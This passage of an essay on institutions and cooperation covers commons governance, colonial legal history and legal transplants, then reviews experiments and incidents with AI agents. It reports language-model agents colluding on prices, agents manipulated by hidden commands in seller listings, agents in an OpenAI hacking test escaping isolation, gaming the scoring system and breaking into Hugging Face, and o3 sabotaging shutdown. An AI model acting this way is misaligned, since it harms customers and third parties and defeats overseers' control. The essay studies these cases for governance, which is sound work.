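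This is good evidence that successful communities tend to have these features, but it doesn't establish that the features made them successful. A village whose people get on well may find it easy both to appoint a monitor and to avoid overfishing. Many case studies also don't mention some of the principles, and an author may be more likely to describe a monitor when monitoring seemed to matter. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom had developed the principles, although they reduced the risk of bias by using the original authors' conclusions when these differed from their own.

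Researchers can better identify the cause by introducing one of the features themselves. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a brief from the governance research network EGAP, summarises work in six countries. Community monitoring significantly reduced the use of shared resources and increased users' satisfaction with them. So monitoring can help even where outsiders suggest it.

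Getting people to adopt monitoring is difficult. In Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, researchers offered groundwater monitoring to 80 communities that increasingly depended on wells but did not measure the water in them. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few took it up, despite careful preparation. Uptake was less likely where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, so the communities that most needed help organising themselves were among the least able to use it.

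### Rich countries and good courts

Rich countries generally have better courts and safer property than poor ones, but they can also afford better courts. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) uses the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies to try to separate cause from effect. It argues that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and demanded laws that protected their property. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers sent few settlers and set up governments to extract gold, crops and labour. These arrangements outlasted colonial rule.

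The death rates are useful because they are unlikely to affect incomes today except through the institutions they helped to create. If that assumption holds, economists can take only the differences in institutions that the death rates predict and test whether they go with differences in income. Acemoglu and his co-authors did this for 64 former colonies, using a ten-point score for how safe investors' property was from government seizure. By their estimate, the gap of about 2.2 points between Nigeria and Chile would by itself make Chile roughly eight times as rich as Nigeria.

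David Albouy (2012) challenged the data, pointing out that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates borrowed from other countries, sometimes on mistaken evidence. Soldiers on campaign die faster than soldiers in barracks, and he argued that the original paper mixed the two in a way that favoured its conclusion. After he adjusted for these problems, the link between death rates and safe property became too weak to support the estimate. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in the same year that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They found that their result held when they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

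*Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) raises another objection, which more accurate data on death rates would not remove. Settlers brought their education and skills as well as their laws, and we can't use the death rates to determine which of these made the colonies rich. The paper favours education. It also objects to the score for safe property, because a dictator who merely chooses not to seize factories can earn a good one without any law to restrain him. South Korea grew quickly under authoritarian rulers and became a democracy later, which fits the paper's view that poor countries often grow first and improve their political institutions afterwards.

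Both sides think secure property matters. They disagree about whether it came from lasting constraints on rulers or from the policies that particular rulers chose, and about how much credit educated people deserve. The comparison of countries therefore only weakly supports the claim that adopting the right constitution can make a country prosperous.

### Merchants and their outsiders

The dispute over the Maghribi traders is about whether reputation can work without courts. The evidence comes from merchants' letters that survived in a synagogue storeroom in old Cairo. In one of Greif's best-known cases, a trader accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement. When the news spread, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with the agent. Greif takes this as a sign of collective punishment, since merchants who had lost nothing gave up a business partner.

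Edwards and Ogilvie think Greif infers too much from a few letters. They read the letters as showing individual merchants protecting themselves from a man they no longer trusted, which would not require a coalition. They also point to traders who took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts. Greif replied that courts played little part in relations between merchants and agents, and that Edwards and Ogilvie had misread some of the documents.

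Almost everybody accepts that reputation mattered to the Maghribi traders. The disagreement is over whether it would have been enough without judges, and a few hundred letters from people who had judges may never settle that. The traders are therefore a weak precedent for a system that relies on reputation alone.

Guilds, which were associations of merchants or craftsmen, are often praised for enforcing contracts and keeping up standards. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), Ogilvie finds that they also restricted competition, kept prices high and commonly shut out women, Jews and migrants. Rulers protected the guilds' privileges in return for a share of the profits. She concludes that guilds lasted for centuries because they benefited powerful people, whether or not they made the economy more efficient.

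Guild members could thus cooperate well with one another while conspiring against everyone else. Masters who dealt honestly among themselves might still bar a weaver's widow from working a loom. Anyone who cites a long-lived institution as a success should also count the people it excluded, because they were disadvantaged by rules they had no say in.

### Copying the law

Many countries took their law from elsewhere, often because a colonial power imposed it. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003) compared how well the legal systems of 49 countries worked, using ratings of things such as the courts, corruption and the safety of contracts. Whether a country had English, French, German or Scandinavian law mattered less than how it had received that law. Legal systems worked better in countries that had developed their own law, had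 adapted foreign law to local conditions, or had people who already knew the foreign law's basic principles. Japan, for instance, reworked European codes before adopting them.

The likely reason is that a legal code works only if people use it. If merchants don't understand a new commercial code, they will settle their disputes in other ways. Judges then see few cases and gain little experience, which gives merchants even less reason to go to court. The study can't rule out that countries able to adapt foreign law were better governed to begin with, but even then the code would not explain the difference in outcomes.

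Governments sometimes copy institutions mainly to please others. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) compares this to a harmless snake that escapes predators because it has the colours of a venomous one. Similarly, a government may set up an anti-corruption agency with a modern statute and a new office, and keep receiving foreign aid even if the agency never prosecutes a minister. Donors can easily see the office, but they might take years to discover that the agency does nothing.

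A small change to incentives can sometimes repair an institution that exists only in form, as when researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. But somebody has to want the repair, and a government that set up an institution to impress donors may prefer to leave it as it is.

These findings justify taking institutions seriously as a way to get cooperation, but not assuming that a rule will work because it worked elsewhere. Formal rules often fail when people have no habit of using them and nobody has a reason to enforce them. Designers of AI systems have an advantage over law reformers when the rule is a permission setting, because the software enforces it wherever it is copied. A register of AI agents or a court for their disputes would still depend on people to bring complaints and officials to act on them, as the commercial code does.

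### Seventy years for one injured hand

A society that can't copy the law it needs has to work it out, and this can take much longer than a new technology takes to spread. In 1837, an engine driver named Nicholas Farwell lost his right hand on a Massachusetts railway after another employee set a switch wrongly. He sued the company. In 1842, the state's highest court ruled that he could recover nothing, because a fellow worker had made the mistake and Farwell's wages of two dollars a day already paid him for the risk.

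Other American courts adopted the rule. Over the following decades, railways, mines and factories injured great numbers of workers, most of whom had to prove in court that the employer was personally at fault. In 1884, Germany introduced compulsory insurance that paid injured workers regardless of who was at fault. Britain passed a compensation law in 1897, and Massachusetts passed one in 1911, 69 years after the ruling against Farwell.

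Ignorance explains little of this delay, because everybody knew that machines injured people, and American reformers could read about the German system by the 1890s. But courts could overturn the laws that legislatures passed. New York made compensation compulsory for some dangerous jobs in 1910, and the state's highest court struck the law down in March 1911 for taking employers' property without due process. Wisconsin and other states adapted the European idea to get past this objection. They made compensation formally optional, but removed the usual legal defences from employers who refused to join. Most states had a compensation law by 1920, and Mississippi passed the last one in 1948.

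## How do AI agents behave under market rules and sanctions?

American states took decades to settle who should pay for injured workers, but researchers can try a rule on AI agents in a simulated market within days. These agents are usually language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researcher describes the situation to a model in words, asks it for a decision such as a price, then works out the result and reports it to the model before the next round. The experiments are more useful for finding what can go wrong than for predicting how often it will, because the profits in most of these games are only numbers in a message and newer models may behave differently.

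### Sellers that avoid competing

Merchants who deal repeatedly can keep one another honest by threatening to retaliate, but sellers can also use this threat at their customers' expense. If two petrol stations each expect the other to match any price cut immediately, neither gains by cutting, and both can charge high prices without discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to prosecute because competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and there may not be one.

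In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents running GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, then set a price and wrote notes for its next decision. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that it cooperate with its rival or revealing that the rival was a computer. The agents couldn't message each other.

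The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. The researchers tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each, and this happened with both. The first set stressed profit, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product. The first led to higher prices, and to total profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Yet agents given the first set also knew that lower prices sell more, and said so when asked. The sentence about undercutting changed the agents' prices without telling them anything new, so a regulator who read both sets would have had trouble guessing which was worse for customers.

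The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's notes don't necessarily reflect what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested this by rewinding the simulation, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to cut prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, which is consistent with retaliation. The researchers report the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4. Several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on this kind of AI.

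Collusion is easy in a market with only two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used four sellers and models from four companies. Each unit costs 1 to make. Each firm earns 0.08 a round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round. If the others then return to the competitive price for good, keeping the high price is more profitable for a seller that values next round's profit at more than (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, of this round's. A seller that cares about long-run profit should value it more than that, so high prices can last.

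When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where many customers stopped buying.

Lee found no significant difference in collusion between mixed-model markets as a whole and single-model markets. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini sellers made a market more collusive because they opened with the highest prices and others followed. But the Gemini sellers earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers beside them, which charged a few cents less. A court that punished the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that gained most. Lee used each company's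 cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum, so more capable models might settle into different roles.

Some evidence comes from real markets, though it involves simpler software. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Agents that shop

High prices are harder to sustain if buyers compare offers well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped for customers, and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The shopping agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. For example, a customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor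 seating. If that meal was worth $40 to the customer and cost $18, the customer gained $22. If the restaurant had no outdoor seating, the customer lost the $18.

When the market showed each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading models still did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and knew nothing about the seating. But the agents chose worse from longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

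A likely cause is that the agents hardly compared offers. Depending on the model, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. This doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but in a long list of poor matches, the first reply often comes from a business that doesn't have what the customer wants. A restaurant selling to such agents would gain more from replying a second sooner than from cutting its prices.

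Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie. Some claimed awards they hadn't won or warned of food poisoning at their competitors, and others hid commands to the shopping agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the business that had hidden them. Newer models may be harder to fool. The simulated market had no reviews or repeat customers, so dishonest restaurants couldn't get a bad reputation, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that would have protected customers.

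In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long trial in which its Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of its employees, negotiating without human help. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes runs in which each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. But people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, and rated the fairness of their deals about as highly as everyone else did.

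This is a problem for any remedy that starts with a complaint. A merchant who received rotten grain knew he had been wronged, but the seller of the bicycle can't tell that he missed out on $27. The trial was small, and all the agents came from the company that ran it, but the difficulty would be the same in a larger market.

### A separate economy for agents

Trouble among trading agents can also spread to people who never used one. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, warns of something similar on a larger scale. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another.

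An economy of AI agents can be designed or emerge on its own, and it can be more or less open to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless somebody intervenes, it will emerge on its own and be open. They would rather design it, and one of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. For example, if two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same week, one could give way in return for some of this currency and later spend it on something its user cares about more. If the currency crashed, people's savings would be less exposed than if the agents had been trading in dollars.

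The separation can only be partial. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because the agent eventually has to pay for a real flat. They also point out that no single company controls how open the boundary is. Keeping one firm's agents inside the sandbox would protect nobody if its competitors' agents traded freely outside. The proposal therefore needs a government or an industry-wide agreement before it can work.

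Economists can't yet say much about how markets of AI agents would behave. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that standard theory assumes buyers who know what they want, while an AI shopper works from incomplete instructions and will sometimes choose wrongly. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are random and independent, but if millions of agents lean towards the same shop, producers can no longer learn from prices what people want. That would undermine Hayek's reason for relying on prices. Experiments also disagree on whether language models have stable preferences.

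In bargaining, a user may get better deals by choosing an unusually stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents can prevent a deal that would have helped both sides. Suppose a seller would accept $50 for a chair and a buyer would pay $70. If the seller's agent refuses anything below $65 and the buyer's agent refuses anything above $55, there is no sale, and the two people miss out on a combined gain of $20.

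AI agents might also cooperate in ways that people can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss the theoretical possibility of agents that read each other's code before they act. For example, a program could deal honestly only with an exact copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trader who used it against another copy would get 3. If he changed his program to cheat, the two would no longer match, so the other program would cheat too and he would get 1. Honest dealing would then be the better choice even in a single round, without a court or a reputation. It isn't obvious how to do this with language models, whose behaviour is hard to predict even for someone who can inspect them. Sellers could also use the same method to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh raise the further possibility that a software company could sell competing firms agents that are good at colluding with one another.

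### Fines for dividing a market

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms decide how much to make, and the price falls as their combined output rises, so each firm would like the other to make less. Lin and colleagues used a version with two goods in 2024. Each good sold for 100 minus half the total quantity on the market. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

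Lin and colleagues reported that firms run by agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market in all ten runs with unequal costs, although the agents couldn't communicate. Each firm left the other to sell the good it could make more cheaply. If both firms do this and act as monopolists, the price of each good is 70 and each firm earns 1,800 a round. If each firm instead makes the best response to the other's output, both firms produce both goods, the price of each good is 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

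Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used this kind of market to test whether enforced rules would stop the agents. Their firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs with the same model and three mixed pairs. They compared 90 runs without rules, 90 in which the agents' instructions contained a written ban on collusion, and 90 in which a program enforced the ban. The program worked like this:

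1. It checked each round's output for signs of collusion, such as one firm making nearly all of a good.
2. At first it only issued a warning.
3. If the signs continued, it took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, and later 75% or 100%.
4. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds.
5. A firm that competed again for two rounds could earn a credit that reduced its penalties.

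Each round, both firms received a notice of their standing and advice on how to recover it. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning severe.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement reduced the average score for all six pairs of firms. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for a pair of firms using Grok, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for a pair using GPT-5 Mini.

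Becker's calculation helps explain why fines could work here. With Lin's figures, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35% of profit costs the firm 630, which is enough to deter it if the chance of being fined is above about 56%. At the top rate of 100%, a 20% chance is enough. Unlike Becker's offenders, who would do this calculation in advance and stay within the rules, most of the agents apparently changed course only after warnings or fines had begun. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines.

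The fines may not fully explain the improvement under the enforced ban. Agents under that ban also received a new notice every round, with advice on what to do, while agents under the written ban got only a fixed text. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of repeated, specific instructions. Testing the same notices without the fines would help separate the two.

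It is also somewhat unclear how much customers gained. The score measures how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each good's production was, and the program fined firms for much the same things. A firm could learn to stay just inside the limits while still restricting its output, a risk that Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. The score can also overstate collusion. Lin's agents often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, the price would be 57.50, below the 63.33 that independent firms would charge, yet the split would count as severe collusion. Total profits were 16% lower under enforcement than without rules, but the fines themselves may account for part of that fall.

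More fundamentally, the researchers supplied most of the conditions that institutions usually have to create. Their enforcer saw every unit of output, couldn't take a bribe and collected every fine. The firms couldn't change their names, hide their assets or move abroad, and there were only two of them. The experiment is good evidence that agents can respond to sanctions under these conditions, but it doesn't show how to create them. A real competition authority would often see only prices, and would first have to find out who was running the agent.

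### Fishing from one lake

The firms in the duopoly had to obey the researchers' rules, unlike Ostrom's villagers, who wrote their own. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim to study how AI agents manage a shared resource. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agents play people who fish from the same lake for up to 12 months, alternating between deciding how much to catch and discussing it. The game ends early if the fish run out.

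Suppose the lake holds at most 100 fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round. If they catch 50 each round, the remaining 50 become 100 again, and the agents can keep fishing indefinitely. If they try to catch 60 each round, the lake holds 80 fish in the second round and 40 in the third, when the agents catch all that remain.

Most of the groups failed, although *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models survived more often. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reports that models trained to reason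 at length became free riders in public goods games, the kind of game that Fehr and Gächter ran with students. Models that reason better may also be better at working out that free riding earns them more. If so, they would need good rules more than weaker models do.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make their own rules. Five agents fished from a lake like GovSim's, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. After fishing, they could propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the software carried out any law that won a majority. A law could limit catches, fine agents, share out savings or expel a member. Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each version of the game 40 times.

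When the lake could produce more than enough fish, 21 of the 40 groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 30 of the groups with laws. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Taken alone, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and adjusting for that raised the figure to 21%.

Laws barely helped when food was scarce. In the hardest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one group with laws succeeded, and none without laws did. Agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could survive, which Rehm's measure counts as a success. But across all the versions, only 1.6% of the proposals that would visibly expel a particular agent passed. This wasn't obviously a failure, since many people would also refuse to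 save a group by voting to expel a named colleague.

Rehm found that agents' votes on the same law depended heavily on how it was presented. When the ballot showed that the law would expel a particular agent immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the ballot didn't name anyone, 55% were. Showing the agents the full program didn't remove the difference, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words. Whoever writes the ballots for a society of such agents could have more influence over its laws than any voter.

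Two changes helped in the hardest version. Letting the agents reason for longer raised the number of successful groups from one to 11, though all 11 lost members. A shared reserve of 100 fish also led to 11 successes, and in ten of those all five agents survived, so the number of successful groups doesn't show how many agents survived. The result for longer reasoning seems to conflict with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but that paper used a different game. In its public goods game, a free rider profits from the others' contributions, while an agent that helps to empty the lake will soon starve with everyone else.

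*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, argues that safety researchers should test models together with the rules they live under. Agents that share tools or a limited budget have a commons they can exhaust. The paper focuses on whether agents can understand a sanction, whether it is proportionate to the offence and whether anyone can reverse it, rather than calling for more punishment. For example, a system might lose a useful member by permanently cutting off an agent that had exceeded its budget because of a typing error. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results, but the human experiments, in which people often punished cooperators, support its caution.

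### Agents that organised themselves

AI agents can also develop rules without being asked to. In a laboratory game that Baronchelli describes, language models earned a reward when they chose the same name for something as their partner. Populations settled on one name without central direction. A population could develop a strong preference for a name even when no member showed that preference alone.

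A more serious case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone. Törnberg recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and developed common conventions. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information about the test.

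OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days investigating on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the report that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results.

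Törnberg treats this as agents building an institution, and it partly fits the definition. The agents had shared conventions and a division of labour, though only for about a week, and it isn't clear that they penalised anyone who ignored the conventions. They also didn't need to solve the merchants' problem, because they were all working on the same test and probably lost nothing by sharing discoveries. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that agents with competing owners would trust one another without courts or contracts.

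The incident matters more for plans to have AI agents check one another, because those plans depend on checkers with separate interests. Hundreds of the agents involved shared the goal of beating the scoring system. Price-setting agents from competing companies reached a similar result without exchanging messages. Developers could give the checkers a different task, use another company's model or reward them for reporting violations, but Lee's mixed markets suggest that a different model isn't enough by itself.

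The failure of isolation also raises a problem for Krier's proposal to limit what agents can say to one another. OpenAI had intended to allow no communication at all. A designer who gives agents a single narrow channel also has to make sure that they can't find another. One failure doesn't show that such limits can't work, and better isolation might have prevented this one.

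## Can the law identify and deter an AI agent?

OpenAI knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but a court will often have to start by finding out whose agents were involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. Someone lets a Claude agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults agents built on a future GPT model, and sends out small, cheap agents built on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using other people's connections without permission, including a defence contractor's, which is a crime.

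By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and the other systems all report that they followed their instructions. The logs show that an agent calling itself Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to sending the approval. It isn't even clear how many suspects there are. The eighteen Claudes could be eighteen actors, a single actor because they began as identical copies, or part of a larger actor that includes the agents they consulted.

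### Tracing an act and telling agents apart

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. "Thin identity" ties an AI's act to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who is behind an account. With it, the police in the story could find out who sent the Claude that approved the connection, then ask whether that person had ordered the break-in or been careless. Users have reasons to make their agents hard to trace, since even a careful user might be sued over something an agent does. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

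"Thick identity" distinguishes one AI actor from another. It requires sorting AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. A court needs this only if it wants to penalise the AI itself, and some legal scholars think such penalties are unnecessary. Jack Balkin, for example, has argued that the law only has to divide rights and duties among the humans involved.

Arbel and colleagues disagree, and compare the AI agent to an employee. If a Wal-Mart worker went on a killing spree, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Wal-Mart. The company usually couldn't have known the worker's plans, whereas the worker could have chosen not to kill anyone. Similarly, a user may choose a well-tested agent, give it sensible instructions and still not foresee what it will do, and checking every step would cost more than the agent saves. Sometimes an agent may have no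 user. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died.

The comparison with Wal-Mart slightly understates the value of human liability, which can work even when the owner can't foresee the harm. An owner who had to pay for any harm an agent caused might use fewer agents, or keep them away from bank accounts. But liability has no effect on owners who are dead, abroad or penniless.

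### Whether an agent has anything to lose

Fines work on people because people want money, and prison works because they want to be free. An AI agent doesn't value money or freedom by default. A developer could train it to, but that would create new dangers. An agent that valued money would have a reason to acquire more than its task required, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work on AI agents, because people can't interpret how these agents decide and the agents act at unprecedented speed and scale.

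Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty can deter an agent that has no feelings. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources such as money and computing power to reach it, so a competent agent will avoid acts that lead to losing them. Such behaviour doesn't require feelings, they argue, since even *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins.

The threat of losing resources deters an agent only if it knows about the penalty, would lose more than it gains, and still needs the resources when the penalty arrives. A fine collected on Monday would not deter an agent that finishes its job on Friday and has no use for the money afterward. The evidence for deterrence is also incomplete. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models adapt to changing legal penalties, but in the duopoly experiment, the fines seem to have worked more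 by correcting behavior than by deterring it.

An agent that needs resources, whatever its goal, has a reason to gather them and to avoid being shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Arbel and colleagues accept that people usually treat this as a risk, and propose using it to deter agents. If they are right, developers don't need to train agents to value money for penalties to work. But the agents that respond most to penalties may also be the most inclined to hoard resources and resist shutdown.

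### Ten copies with one goal

Suppose a travel company deploys an agent whose goal is to win customers, and the agent can expect to win 100 of the people on its contact list. By lying about prices at the start, it could win 20 more, but there is a 50% chance that a court would find out and order its deletion before it got any further. The expected loss of 50 customers is larger than the gain of 20, so the agent does better by being honest.

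Now suppose there are ten copies of the agent, each with its own list, and none of them cares which copy wins a customer. If a court deletes a copy that lied, the other nine take over its list. The expected loss from lying is now zero, so the copies still gain by lying.

The penalty deters the copies again if it takes away something all ten need. Suppose they pay for advertising and computing from one account, and every $10 they spend brings in a customer. If they had to pay a $500 fine, they would get 50 fewer customers. With a 50% chance of the fine, the expected loss is 25 customers, which is more than the 20 they would gain.

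But copies don't necessarily share a goal in this way. An agent trained to be helpful may aim to help users itself, rather than aim for users to get help from anyone. If each copy counts only the customers it wins itself, deletion deters it again. The fine no longer deters it, because if the loss is spread evenly, only a tenth falls on the copy that lied. The table gives the number of customers a copy can expect to lose by telling a lie worth 20.

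| Penalty | All copies share one goal | Each counts only its own customers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the copy that lied | 0 | 50 |
| Take $500 from the shared account | 25 | 2.5 |

Arbel and colleagues make the same point with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never stop Betty. If the twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and may give Betty all her own savings before a court can take them. To deter the twins, the law has to treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

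It may be hard to tell which case applies to a group of AI agents. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The evidence is weak because o3 dates from 2025 and warning a model that it will never run again could change its behaviour for other reasons. Copies can also diverge as they receive different instructions and build up different memories.

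### A register of agents

Hadfield bases her register of agents on company registration. A company must file a legal address and name somebody to receive court papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. An agent's entry would serve the same purpose. Legislators would still have to decide whether the user, the developer or the agent itself should pay. Hadfield adds that if they chose the agent, it would need assets or insurance to meet claims.

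Businesses that deal with agents would do much of the enforcement. They would have to check that an agent's registration was valid, as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Unregistered agents would then struggle to find anyone to trade with, so the government would have less need to hunt for them. The government could also quickly stop a dangerous agent from trading by cancelling its registration.

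In the example, the effect of cancelling an entry depends on what the entry covers. If each of the ten copies has its own entry, cancelling the entry of the copy that lied is much the same as deleting that copy, and the other nine take over its list. If one entry covers all ten, cancelling it ends the whole operation, and they lose about 1,000 customers. This would deter almost any lie, but a regulator might hesitate to close a company's sales operation over one false price.

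Some people can't check an agent's registration, and others don't want to. A pedestrian doesn't choose the self-driving car that hits him, and a money launderer may prefer an agent that nobody can trace. Arbel and colleagues therefore want registration to become compulsory, with penalties for businesses that fail to check it. Sellers would ordinarily see only that an agent's credential was valid, as with a payment card, but investigators could identify the owner.

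In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering agents as legal objects tied to identified people or companies. Each agent would carry legal terms written as software, and a program would check its actions against them. The program could easily block a purchase above a spending limit, but blocking a lie about prices would be harder because the program would have to recognise the lie. The scheme would mainly provide thin identity. A customer could find the travel company, but a court would still have to work out which penalty would affect the ten copies.

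### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It would be a legal person with limited liability, like an ordinary corporation, but it would have to disclose its owners. Courts could make the owners pay more than they had invested in cases of fraud or if they had put too little money into the A-corp.

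The owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key. The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a signature made with that key or with a limited pass issued by the manager. One copy's pass might let it inspect network settings without changing them, while another's might let it spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the pass against a public register before accepting an order. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the pass to the manager, the A-corp and the human owner, which solves the problem of thin identity. The A-corp couldn't shift blame to one of its copies, because the copies would have no separate legal existence.

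If the ten copies in the example worked for one A-corp, a court could take $500 from its account without knowing how many copies there were or which of them had lied. This deters copies that share a goal. If each copy's goal counts only its own customers, the court can rely on the manager to deter them. The manager loses money when a copy lies, so it has a reason to watch the copies and cancel a liar's pass, which is as bad for the liar as deletion. An ordinary company deals with a dishonest salesman in much the same way.

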